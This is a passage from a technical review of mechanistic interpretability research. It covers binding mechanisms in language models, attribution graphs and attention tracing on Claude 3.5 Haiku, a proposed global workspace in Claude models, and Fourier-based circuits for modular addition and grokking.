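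Another test changes the address each drink carries. When the same story puts Carla's sentence before Bob's, "beer" carries the labels for character 2 and object 2. Copying the drinks' residual streams from that version into the original should make the model retrieve "beer" when asked about Carla. It did, most clearly at layers 33 to 38.

Neither character can see what the other does unless the story says so, so the correct answer to what Bob believes is in the cup is "unknown". Adding "Bob can observe Carla's actions" changes it to "coffee". Patching the added sentence alone changed the model's answer at layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer alone changed it after layer 31. Between those layers, the answer changed only when both were patched, as expected if a pointer in one place has to match an address in the other. Stories with two characters weren't enough to identify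 what this third lookback retrieves.

The main experiments each used 80 examples that the model had answered correctly, so they explain its correct answers better than its mistakes. Prakash and colleagues also report results for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, and for a separate set of stories. They caution against taking any of these results as evidence of humanlike thought.

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang et al., 2026) describes a system of AI agents that proposes and runs interpretability experiments. In one of its studies, a model learns that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is really in New Jersey. The model is then asked either where James believes the final is or where it really is. In the small model Pythia-1B, zeroing one head lowered accuracy on the belief question from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on the factual question stayed at 71%.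 Zeroing three other heads lowered accuracy on the factual question from 78% to 21% and raised it on the belief question to 100%. This is good evidence that different heads matter for the two questions, but the ablations don't show whether any of those heads performs a lookback.

### More than one way to find an item

In a story with two characters, everyone is either first or last. That turns out to be convenient for a mechanism based on order. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) used longer contexts and found that retrieval by position works well near the beginning and end but becomes vague in the middle. Models supplement it with two others. For "Ann loves pie", followed by more people and foods and then by "Who loves pie?", the three work like this:

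- The *positional* mechanism retrieves the name at a certain place in the order.
- The *lexical* mechanism retrieves the name bound to the word "pie".
- The *reflexive* mechanism uses a pointer that leads directly to "Ann".

The mixture appeared in nine models, from 2 to 72 billion parameters, and on ten tasks. So the order labels that Prakash and colleagues found may be real but only part of what a model uses when a story has more characters.

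Sometimes the question gives a condition, such as "is a fruit", instead of a name, and the model has to find the list item that meets it. In 2025, Arnab Sen Sharma and colleagues described *filter heads*, a small number of attention heads that encode the condition in their queries. The items provide the keys, and the head attends to those that fit. When the researchers copied the query for "is a fruit" into a run with a different list, the head picked out the fruit there. This also worked with lists in other formats and languages, so the heads had not just stored the original answer's location.

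This generality has a limit. If the question comes before the list, the model can instead check each item as it reads and store a flag on those that fit, so that at the end it only has to find the flag. Two prompts with the same list, question and answer can therefore rely on different mechanisms because they present the information in a different order.

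## Two-step questions and planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku: tracing features through a whole model

The names circuit in GPT-2 small doesn't cover what the MLP layers do, which is a serious gap for questions that require knowledge. A model could complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" either by working out that the state is Texas and then recalling its capital, or by having memorised that "Austin" tends to follow sentences like this one.

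In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for telling such explanations apart. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. The method produces an *attribution graph*, a diagram of how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output on one prompt.

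### A replacement for the MLP layers

A *transcoder* is trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, using a few features at a time. It therefore models a step of the computation, unlike a sparse autoencoder. Each feature has a set of input weights, which determine when it is active, and an output vector, which it adds to the residual stream. From these, a researcher can calculate how much one feature contributes to another.

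Ameisen and colleagues used a *cross-layer transcoder*. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. For layer ℓ,

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream, a(ℓ) lists the feature activations, and ŷ(ℓ) is the reconstructed MLP output. E holds the input weights and D the output vectors. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. Training uses the same two kinds of penalty as a sparse autoencoder.

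Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder can write to many layers, which makes the graphs shorter. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced this chain with features in the first layer, but the original model may have such a chain. In the layer-by-layer graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other. The shorter graph does not show this interaction.

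Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoder, while keeping the original attention heads, gives a *replacement model*. For an 18-layer research model, a replacement model with 10 million features matched the original's most likely next token about 50% of the time. The test used only prompts where the original predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence, so that very easy predictions wouldn't inflate the score. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at an average token. It was less accurate, with a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the research model's.

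### Building and testing a graph

A replacement model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor guide to any particular answer. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add an *error term* at every layer and token, which is the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's version. They also freeze the attention shares and the divisors in the rescaling steps at their values from the original run. The corrected model gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two models work the same way.

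Freezing these parts makes the calculation simple. The weight of the edge from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* is

edge(s → t) = activation of s × connection strength from s to t

The connection strength is the sum of all the direct routes from the output vectors of *s* to the input weights of *t*, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Routes through other features appear as paths of several edges. The table uses invented numbers to show how contributions might add up for a feature that promotes the word "Austin".

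| Source | Activation | Connection strength | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 4.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Say a capital | 3.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Dallas | 5.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Error term | | | −0.3 |
| Total | | | 3.4 |

If the threshold is 1.0, the feature's activation is 3.4. "Dallas" is the most active source, but "Texas" contributes four times as much because its connection is stronger. The error term has no incoming edges, so nobody can trace that part of the total further back.

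Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide what to keep, the researchers take the absolute values of the edges into each node and scale them to add up to 1. They multiply these shares along every path from a node to the output and add up the products, which gives the node's influence score. Keeping only the most influential nodes typically reduces the number of nodes tenfold, and the smaller graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour.

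Researchers then group the remaining features by hand. When the 18-layer model completed the invented acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, so the researchers treated the three features as one group, called a *supernode*. Grouping makes a graph readable, but the choice of groups is subjective. The researchers tried automatic clustering, but no version produced all the groups they needed.

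The last step is to test the graph in the original model. Lindsey and colleagues change a group of features, often to the negative of its normal activation, and pass the change on through the original MLP outputs. If the graph is right, the groups that depend on the altered one should weaken and the others should stay about the same. They fixed their labels and groups before making these measurements, which limited how much they could adjust their explanation to fit the results.

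These tests are coarse. The researchers usually alter several features at once, freeze attention, and choose the range of layers that gives the largest effect. Within that range, the procedure blocks indirect effects, so some agreement with the graph is automatic. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. Across many pairs of features, the first feature's influence on the second in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first. In a separate test, the researchers changed an activation in the whole corrected model. One layer later, the effects resembled those in the original model, but the differences grew considerably with each further layer.

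### Dallas, Texas, Austin

For the Dallas prompt, the graph has one path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features and another from the word "capital" to features that promote naming a capital. Both paths lead to features that promote "Austin".

Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the ones for naming a capital, and the model gave the capitals of other states. Inhibiting the features for the word "capital" weakened the ones for naming a capital and left the Texas features largely unchanged. Inhibiting the features for naming a capital made the model complete the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. The two parts of the question therefore depend on features that can change separately.

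The most informative test replaced the middle step. Lindsey and colleagues ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the "California" features. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin cannot explain this answer, so the later features must use the state to find the capital.

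Other swaps also worked, but places that aren't US states sometimes required stronger injections. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these places may fit less naturally into the circuit. They also found shortcut reasoning alongside the two steps, so only part of the model's support for "Austin" comes from "Texas". The experiment shows that the two-step route exists and can determine the answer, but not that the model always reasons this way about capitals.

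### A rhyme chosen before the line

Haiku writes one token at a time, so it could write a line of verse without planning and choose a rhyme only when it reaches the last word. Lindsey and colleagues expected to find this. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Tracing back from the planned word "rabbit" led to the line break before the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for rhyming with that sound, which activated features for the candidate words "rabbit" and "habit". In the graph, these candidate features had positive edges to features at the end of the second line that promote "rabbit".

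Three findings support the idea that these features work as a plan:

- **Place.** Replacing "rabbit" and "habit" with a feature for "green" changed the last word only when the researchers did so at the line break. The same change at other tokens had no effect.
- **Wording.** The "rabbit" features contributed to the earlier word "like" through features that are active before comparisons. Inhibiting them changed the wording to suit "habit".
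- **Other poems.** The researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 random poems. In 70% of cases, the new line ended with the injected word.

The model also rewrote the rest of the line to fit the injected word. After a first line about moonlight, injecting "green" produced a line about a verdant meadow. In another poem, injecting "rabbit" produced a line ending in "a timid hare", so the feature evidently affects the line's subject as well as the choice of one token.

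Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may lack features for some planned words, or the model may not always plan. Hanna and Ameisen returned to rhyme planning in 2026 with a stricter definition. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), they require that a feature represent a word before the model writes it and that changing the feature affect whether the word appears.

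### One prompt, or every prompt

An attribution graph describes one run of the model. It doesn't show whether the model would use the same features to name the capital of the state containing Miami, or even to answer a reworded question about Dallas.

Comparing graphs from different prompts can show how much of a mechanism they share. Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese through similar circuits, with shared features for "small" and "opposite" and separate ones for the language. When researchers inserted "synonym" features from an English prompt, the model produced synonyms in all three languages. Of the 27 features they assigned to the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 remained in all three graphs after pruning. The general procedure was the same across languages, but the features that mattered most varied.

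A more ambitious approach is to leave individual prompts aside and read the weights, as Olah and colleagues did with curve detectors. If *s* and *t* are two features at the same token, the direct connection between them through the residual stream is

V(s, t) = (sum of the output vectors of s at the layers before t reads) · (input weights of t)

Ameisen and colleagues call this a *virtual weight*. It is the same for every prompt, so a complete list of virtual weights would be a wiring diagram of the replacement model, apart from connections that run through attention.

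In practice, most of the diagram is clutter, because millions of features share one residual stream and interference connects nearly every pair, as in the toy models of superposition. Two features may have a large virtual weight between them even if no text ever activates both, in which case the weight has no effect on what the model does. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

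They tried two remedies. One was to look only at features that are active on a narrow set of prompts. This worked for two-digit addition, where most of the remaining connections made sense. The other was to take account of which features are active together:

TWERA(s, t) = V(s, t) × average(activation of s × activation of t) / average(activation of t)

*Target-weighted expected residual attribution* (TWERA) measures the source's average direct contribution to the target, with more weight on cases where the target is strongly active. In an invented example with four tokens, the target promotes "Austin" and has activations of 2, 1, 0 and 0.

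| Source | Activations on the four tokens | Virtual weight | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Volcano | 0, 0, 4, 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| California | 0, 0, 0, 4 | −0.9 | 0 |

The connection from "volcano" to "Austin" is three times as strong as the one from "Texas", but the filter removes it, as intended, because "volcano" and "Austin" are never active together. The filter also removes the connection from "California", which might be useful for keeping "Austin" switched off. A feature that reliably prevents another from becoming active is never active at the same time, so a filter based on joint activity removes real inhibition as well as irrelevant connections.

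For the feature that promotes games, ranking by TWERA revealed many more connections that made sense and kept the best ones from the original list. It also gave high scores to some features with tiny virtual weights just because they were often active with the target, so a high score can mean little more than that two features occur in the same texts. Ameisen and colleagues had some success with their global weights, but found most connections between features hard to understand.

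### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the published examples as successes and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate is their informal judgment, so it can't be used as a success rate for other researchers' questions.

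Some failures come from the transcoder. When a user disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled capitals and spelling, Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features. The transcoder can also divide a concept too finely. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no single feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders made this worse because their features were more specific, while smaller ones captured less of the computation. The graphs also omit inactive features, so finding where one feature suppresses another, as in the circuit for recognising familiar names, requires a separate search.

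Freezing the attention shares causes the most systematic failures. After a sentence about visiting Aunt Sally, Haiku completes "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output. An induction head would explain why the model attended to that token, but the graph treats attention as fixed and doesn't show this. Ameisen and colleagues concede that this is a step backwards from earlier methods. On multiple-choice questions, the graph likewise traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how the model chose that option.

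In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published a way to include these choices. The query and the key behind an attention score each come from a residual stream, which a sparse autoencoder can split into features. Suppose features with strengths aᵢ and directions vᵢ make up the stream at the current token, and features with strengths bⱼ and directions uⱼ make up the stream at an earlier one. Apart from bias and error terms, the score is then

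score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ × (W_Q vᵢ) · (W_K uⱼ)

Each term belongs to one pair of features, so a researcher can list the pairs that made the head attend to a token. One hundred active features on each side give 10,000 pairs. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much of each edge passes through each head. To do this, they train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, because the number of possible routes through chains of heads grows exponentially with the distance between two features. With these autoencoders, however, edges through the MLP layers are no longer linear, so they may hold only for very small changes around one prompt.

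This method showed that the Aunt Sally sentence involves a looser form of induction. At the first "Sally", heads match first names with titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", and copy over the information that this is an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", another set of heads attends to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. Removing the feature for "name of an aunt or uncle" from the keys stopped the copying, and Haiku predicted common names for aunts instead. At "Sally", Haiku stores a category as well as the identity of the previous token, which is what the two-layer models studied by Elhage and colleagues would have stored.

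The team had to alter roughly 3 to 10% of the heads to produce this effect. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many. This suggests that the other heads normally compensate for the altered ones, the same kind of backup that hid the importance of name movers in GPT-2 small.

The method also supplied the missing part of the French antonym circuit. Features for "opposite" in the query lead certain heads to attend to the adjective and turn "small" into "large". Inhibiting these features made the model offer synonyms of "small". In the multiple-choice example, some heads attend to options that carry a "correct answer" feature, and more strongly when the text requires a choice. But a score for one token only partly explains a head's attention, which also depends on the scores of other tokens. Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to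 find the interactions that kept a head from attending elsewhere.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) applies a related idea to two mechanisms from the previous section, filter heads and binding labels. It finds the parts of a head's query space that hold each kind of feature, calculates how much each part adds to the attention score, and measures how much of the score remains unexplained.

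### Open models and automatic labels

Nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the Haiku experiments, because the model's weights aren't public. Replications therefore use other models and test the method more than any particular finding. In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode published replications and extensions. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) announced this work along with tools on the website Neuronpedia that let people generate graphs for the open model Qwen3 4B and test them by steering.

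Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* tested circuit tracing on a mechanism that researchers already understand, the GPT-2 circuit for completing a range of years with a later year. The cross-layer transcoder recovered interesting structure with little guidance, but there were hints that it divides up the computation differently from other sparse models. If so, the features in a graph may depend partly on the tool used to find them.

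Other groups have traced circuits in different models and with different methods. Arora and colleagues repeated one of the Haiku case studies on another model using MLP neurons and got similar results. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained a separate transcoder for each layer of Gemma-3-4b-it, an open model that takes images and text, and relied on human experts to derive the final circuits. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) used the open-source library circuit-tracer to study how models handle several languages. It kept the features responsible for 80% of the effect on the output, and the edges responsible for 95%.

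Much of the recent work on tools is meant to reduce labour. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for training cross-layer transcoders and building attribution graphs at larger scale. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* automates the grouping and labelling of features, which Ameisen and colleagues did by hand. Automatic labels would make it practical to compare hundreds of graphs instead of a few, but they would repeat any mistakes in those graphs because the software takes finished graphs as its input. Researchers would still need to test the labels with interventions.

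### A shared format for intermediate steps

The California swap raises the question of whether only the circuit for capitals can use the model's representation of "Texas", or whether circuits for state flowers and governors can use it too. One graph isn't enough to answer this. If every circuit needed its own version of "Texas", researchers would have to explain each one separately.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) report evidence for a shared format. Anthropic introduced the paper on 6 July in *A global workspace in language models* (2026). The title refers to *global workspace theory*, a proposal in neuroscience that information becomes consciously accessible when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. The researchers looked for representations that play a similar role in Claude models,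 and take no position on whether the models have experiences.

They measured these representations with the *Jacobian lens*. A Jacobian is a table of rates, in this case the rate at which each number in the final residual stream changes with each number in the stream at an earlier layer. For each layer ℓ, they averaged this table over tokens and 1,000 prompts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t), for every token t and every t′ from t onwards

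Here h_ℓ(t) is the residual stream at token t. Multiplying it by J(ℓ), and then by the weights that normally turn the final stream into output scores, gives a score for every word or word piece in the vocabulary. A high score means that, averaged over many contexts, the activation would tend to make the model use that word now or later. The averaging has a similar purpose to TWERA, because the rates on any one prompt mix what a representation generally does with how the model is using it there.

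The lens gives each vocabulary token its own direction at each layer. Usually only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at a time, and together they account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of combinations of a small number of these directions the *J-space*. Its contents seem to serve as a workspace only in the middle layers, from a little over a third of the way through the model until shortly before the output.

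When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appeared in the lens, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the "spider" direction for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, swapping the middle step for a random alternative of the same kind produced the answer that matched the alternative 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5.

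Exchanging spiders for ants took effect about 17% earlier in the model's depth than exchanging the answers directly, so the model was using the animal before it had computed the number. If the "spider" direction simply contained some "8", both exchanges should have taken effect at the same depth. The rhyme result also recurred. After a line ending in "night", the lens showed "fight" as the planned rhyme. Exchanging it for "light" changed the next word from "coming" to "morning", and the line ended in "morning light".

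These experiments show that the directions matter, but not that they matter more than other directions. To compare them, Gurnee and colleagues built a representation of each middle step without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the same concept. They split it into a part inside the J-space, which held roughly 10 to 15% of the variation, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they also prevented the remainder from altering the J-space later in the computation, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%.

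To test for a common format, the researchers used the same direction to exchange "France" for "China" whether the prompt asked for the capital, the language or the continent. Each answer changed to the one for China. A longer series covered 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words. The correct new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials (40%), or in 101 (53%) when they doubled the strength of the exchange. The exchange worked best for countries, and failures were concentrated where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens before the exchange.

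This is good evidence that a step such as "Texas" can have a format that several circuits use, and weaker evidence that most concepts have one. The model's weights also fit this idea. In the middle layers, MLP layers amplified the lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, and certain attention heads copied them between tokens. When the 1% of heads that copied them most selectively were removed, only 67% of the lens's top 25 words remained at the worst-affected layers, compared with 86% when other heads were removed.

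Much of what the model does doesn't depend on this format. When Sonnet 4.5 was given a Spanish passage and asked to name an author who wrote in that language, swapping the lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When it was asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish after the same swap. "Spanish" appeared in the lens in both tasks but affected only one, so reading the lens isn't enough to tell what affects the output. Removing the ten most active lens directions at each token, over a wide enough range of layers, reduced accuracy on the two-step questions to nearly zero, while most predictions on ordinary text changed far less.

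Dehaene and Naccache (2026) wrote an outside commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, after several rounds of questions to the Anthropic team, which revised its report partly in response. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the lens on an open model and concludes that the result neither demonstrates nor rules out subjective experience. Reproducing the lens on one example is much easier than repeating the interventions, and it doesn't establish how widely the shared format occurs outside Claude.

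The lens also assigns directions to single tokens, so its basic form can miss a concept that takes several tokens to write. It finds representations by their effects on later output, so it can't show how "Dallas" produced "Texas". That still requires tracing the edges that lead into the "Texas" feature. Number words were among the least successful cases in the 192 trials. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers outside the workspace, or may represent them in a form that doesn't correspond to the words for them.

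## Addition in small networks and in language models: one algorithm or many rules of thumb

Small networks that only do addition show in detail how a model can calculate with numbers in a form that doesn't match the words for them.

The usual task for small networks is *modular addition*, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, where 10 + 5 = 3. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. The network received each number as an arbitrary token, so nothing in its input indicated that 5 comes after 4.

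### Adding numbers by adding angles

The features this network learned are sines and cosines of its inputs. Researchers call them *Fourier features*, after the mathematics of writing a pattern as a sum of waves. Each has a *frequency* k, the number of times the wave repeats between 0 and 113. With w = 2πk/113, the algorithm has four steps:

1. The starting vector for *a* contains cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle. The vector for *b* contains cos(wb) and sin(wb).
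2. The attention and MLP layers combine these according to two standard identities:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. For every possible answer *c*, the output weights calculate a score from a third identity:

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

4. The network adds up the scores from several frequencies and gives the answer with the highest total.

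A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. This happens when c equals a + b or differs from it by a multiple of 113, so wrapping the sum around at 113 takes no separate step.

For example, 3 + 6 modulo 7 is 2. At frequency 1, adding 1 means moving 51.4 degrees around the circle, so 3 is at (−0.90, 0.43) and 6 is at (0.62, −0.78). The first identity gives (−0.90 × 0.62) − (0.43 × −0.78) = −0.22, and the second gives 0.97. These are the coordinates of 2 on the circle. The table shows the scores for all seven answers.

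| Answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | 1 and 2 together | 1, 2 and 3 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer, 2, scores only 0.38 higher than 1 and 3, because they are next to it on the circle. Frequency 2 arranges the numbers in a different order, with 5 and 6 next to 2. Adding the two scores increases the lead over the closest wrong answer to 1.60, and adding the third frequency increases it to 3.50.

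### Testing the account wave by wave

Nanda and colleagues first examined the weights. The starting vectors used six of 56 possible frequencies, and the rest of the network relied on five of those six. The weights from the 512 MLP neurons to the output scores consisted almost entirely of a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. A matrix built from these ten waves differed from the real one by less than 0.55%. Along the ten matching directions, the neurons' activations followed cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), which explained more than 90% of the variation along each direction. Individually, 433 neurons each mainly followed a single frequency.

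For the ablations, the researchers wrote the output scores for all pairs of inputs as a sum of waves, deleted some of the waves and measured the loss. Deleting any of the five key frequencies raised the loss substantially, and deleting any other frequency did not raise it. Removing the ten directions from the MLP activations made the network do worse than random guessing.

The formula in step 3, summed over the five frequencies with fitted strengths, explained 95% of the variation in the output scores. Replacing the network's scores with the formula's reduced the loss on new pairs by about 80%. The loss was already tiny, so the improvement has no practical value, but it suggests that the unexplained 5% was noise and not a second mechanism. The names circuit in GPT-2 small fell far short of this standard, because it did slightly worse than the full model and responded differently to some ablations.

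### A mechanism that formed before test accuracy rose

The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but failed on the rest, as if it had memorised the answers. After around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training pairs), accuracy on the other 70% rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late and sudden generalisation *grokking*.

Knowing the finished algorithm let Nanda and colleagues look for it in earlier copies of the network. They defined two *progress measures*, quantities that change steadily before an abrupt improvement:

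- *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the output. It measures how good the final mechanism already is.
- *Excluded loss* is the loss on training pairs when those five frequencies are missing. It rises as the network comes to depend on them.

Until epoch 1,400, excluded loss fell along with training loss, so the network was fitting the training data without the key frequencies. From then until epoch 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall as the circuit formed, although training and test loss hardly moved. Test loss dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, while the network lost its memorised answers.

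*Weight decay*, which shrinks all the weights a little at each training step, seems to cause the change. The Fourier circuit solves the task with smaller weights than memorising does, so weight decay favours it once it works. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks never generalised in this way, and with enough training data the delay disappeared. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also describes competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one, and hypothesises that no other kind of circuit matters much for modular addition.

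Induction heads appeared abruptly because each part was nearly useless without the others. In this case the mechanism improved gradually, but the memorised answers hid the improvement. Researchers can't calculate the progress measures without knowing which frequencies the finished network uses, and Nanda and colleagues had no way to predict when a jump would come.

### The clock and the pizza

Nanda and colleagues got broadly similar results when they varied the number of layers, the amount of training data and the prime modulus. Recent studies of newly trained networks are consistent with these results. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) found that five Fourier components of the MLP activations were necessary and sufficient for a network's performance. *Assign and Add* (2026) found the same kind of periodic neurons in a model that had to combine modular addition with assigning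 values to symbols.

But a small change to the architecture can produce a different algorithm from the same features. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the algorithm above the *clock*. It has to multiply a number that depends on *a* by one that depends on *b*, which attention can do. When Zhong and colleagues fixed all the attention shares at a constant, the network still learned to add perfectly, using a method they call the *pizza*.

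The pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have averages on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the average is on. That takes absolute values instead of products, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons can produce an absolute value as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The resulting score is approximately

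|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the length of the average, and the second is the clock's score. The first causes trouble for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs average to the centre even though their sums are 8 and 10. In the modulo 7 example, 3 and 6 are nearly opposite at frequency 1, so the first factor leaves only 0.22 of the clock's score. That factor is 0.90 at frequency 2 and 0.62 at frequency 3, so using several circles largely fixes the problem.

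Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the algorithms apart, because both networks were always right in normal use and could not be distinguished by their answers. When they kept only one circle of the pizza network's starting vectors, its accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero for particular values of a − b. With three circles, the pizza network reached 91.4% and the clock network 100%. With one circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the pizza network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

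Zhong and colleagues then varied how much of the ordinary attention a network kept. As attention increased, the networks switched quite sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, and wider networks needed more attention to switch. Some networks may use one algorithm on some circles and the other on the rest.

Many networks used neither in a recognisable form. Only about 34% of the one-layer networks that solved the task had starting vectors that met the researchers' test for circles, and among deeper networks the share was 6% to 12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. The test was strict, and Zhong and colleagues didn't analyse these networks in detail, but the result makes the mod-113 transformer look less typical.

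### Shuffles, cosets and a common template

The numbers in modular addition form a *group*, a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third and for undoing each combination. The ways of shuffling a deck of cards also form a group, because one shuffle followed by another amounts to a third shuffle. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) used groups to ask whether different networks learn the same thing.

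They proposed an algorithm based on *representations*. A representation assigns a matrix R(a) to each member of the group so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining members. The score for an answer c is

trace(R(a) R(b) R(c⁻¹))

where c⁻¹ undoes c, and the trace is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. The right answer makes the product the identity matrix, which has the highest trace. In modular addition the matrices are rotations. A rotation by an angle θ has a trace of 2 cos θ, which is the clock's score apart from the factor of 2. For the six shuffles of three cards, one representation gives the right answer a score of 2, three wrong answers 0 and the other two −1.

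*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes a challenge to this generalisation. Stander and colleagues reverse-engineered networks trained on shuffles under the same conditions and found circuits based on *cosets*, such as the set of all shuffles that put a particular card on top. McCracken and colleagues regard this as a refutation of the representation algorithm. The disagreement may be milder than that, since weights that depend only on which card is on top also belong, apart from a constant, to a single representation.

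Their own proposal covers the clock, pizza and coset circuits with one template, modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem, under which a number in a limited range can be identified by its remainders. For example, if a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it is one of 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it is one of 10, 23, 36 and so on, so it must be 10, the only number in both lists.

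A prime such as 113 can't be split into smaller factors, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. McCracken and colleagues replace exact cosets with *approximate cosets*, groups of numbers that are close together on one frequency's circle. For example, in the table for 3 + 6, frequency 1 gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, and frequency 2 gives positive scores to 2, 5 and 6, so only 2 is in both groups.

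The template also predicts roughly how many frequencies a network needs. If the frequencies are random, the right answer has at least a probability ρ of beating every wrong one by more than a fraction δ of its own score whenever the number of frequencies m satisfies

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

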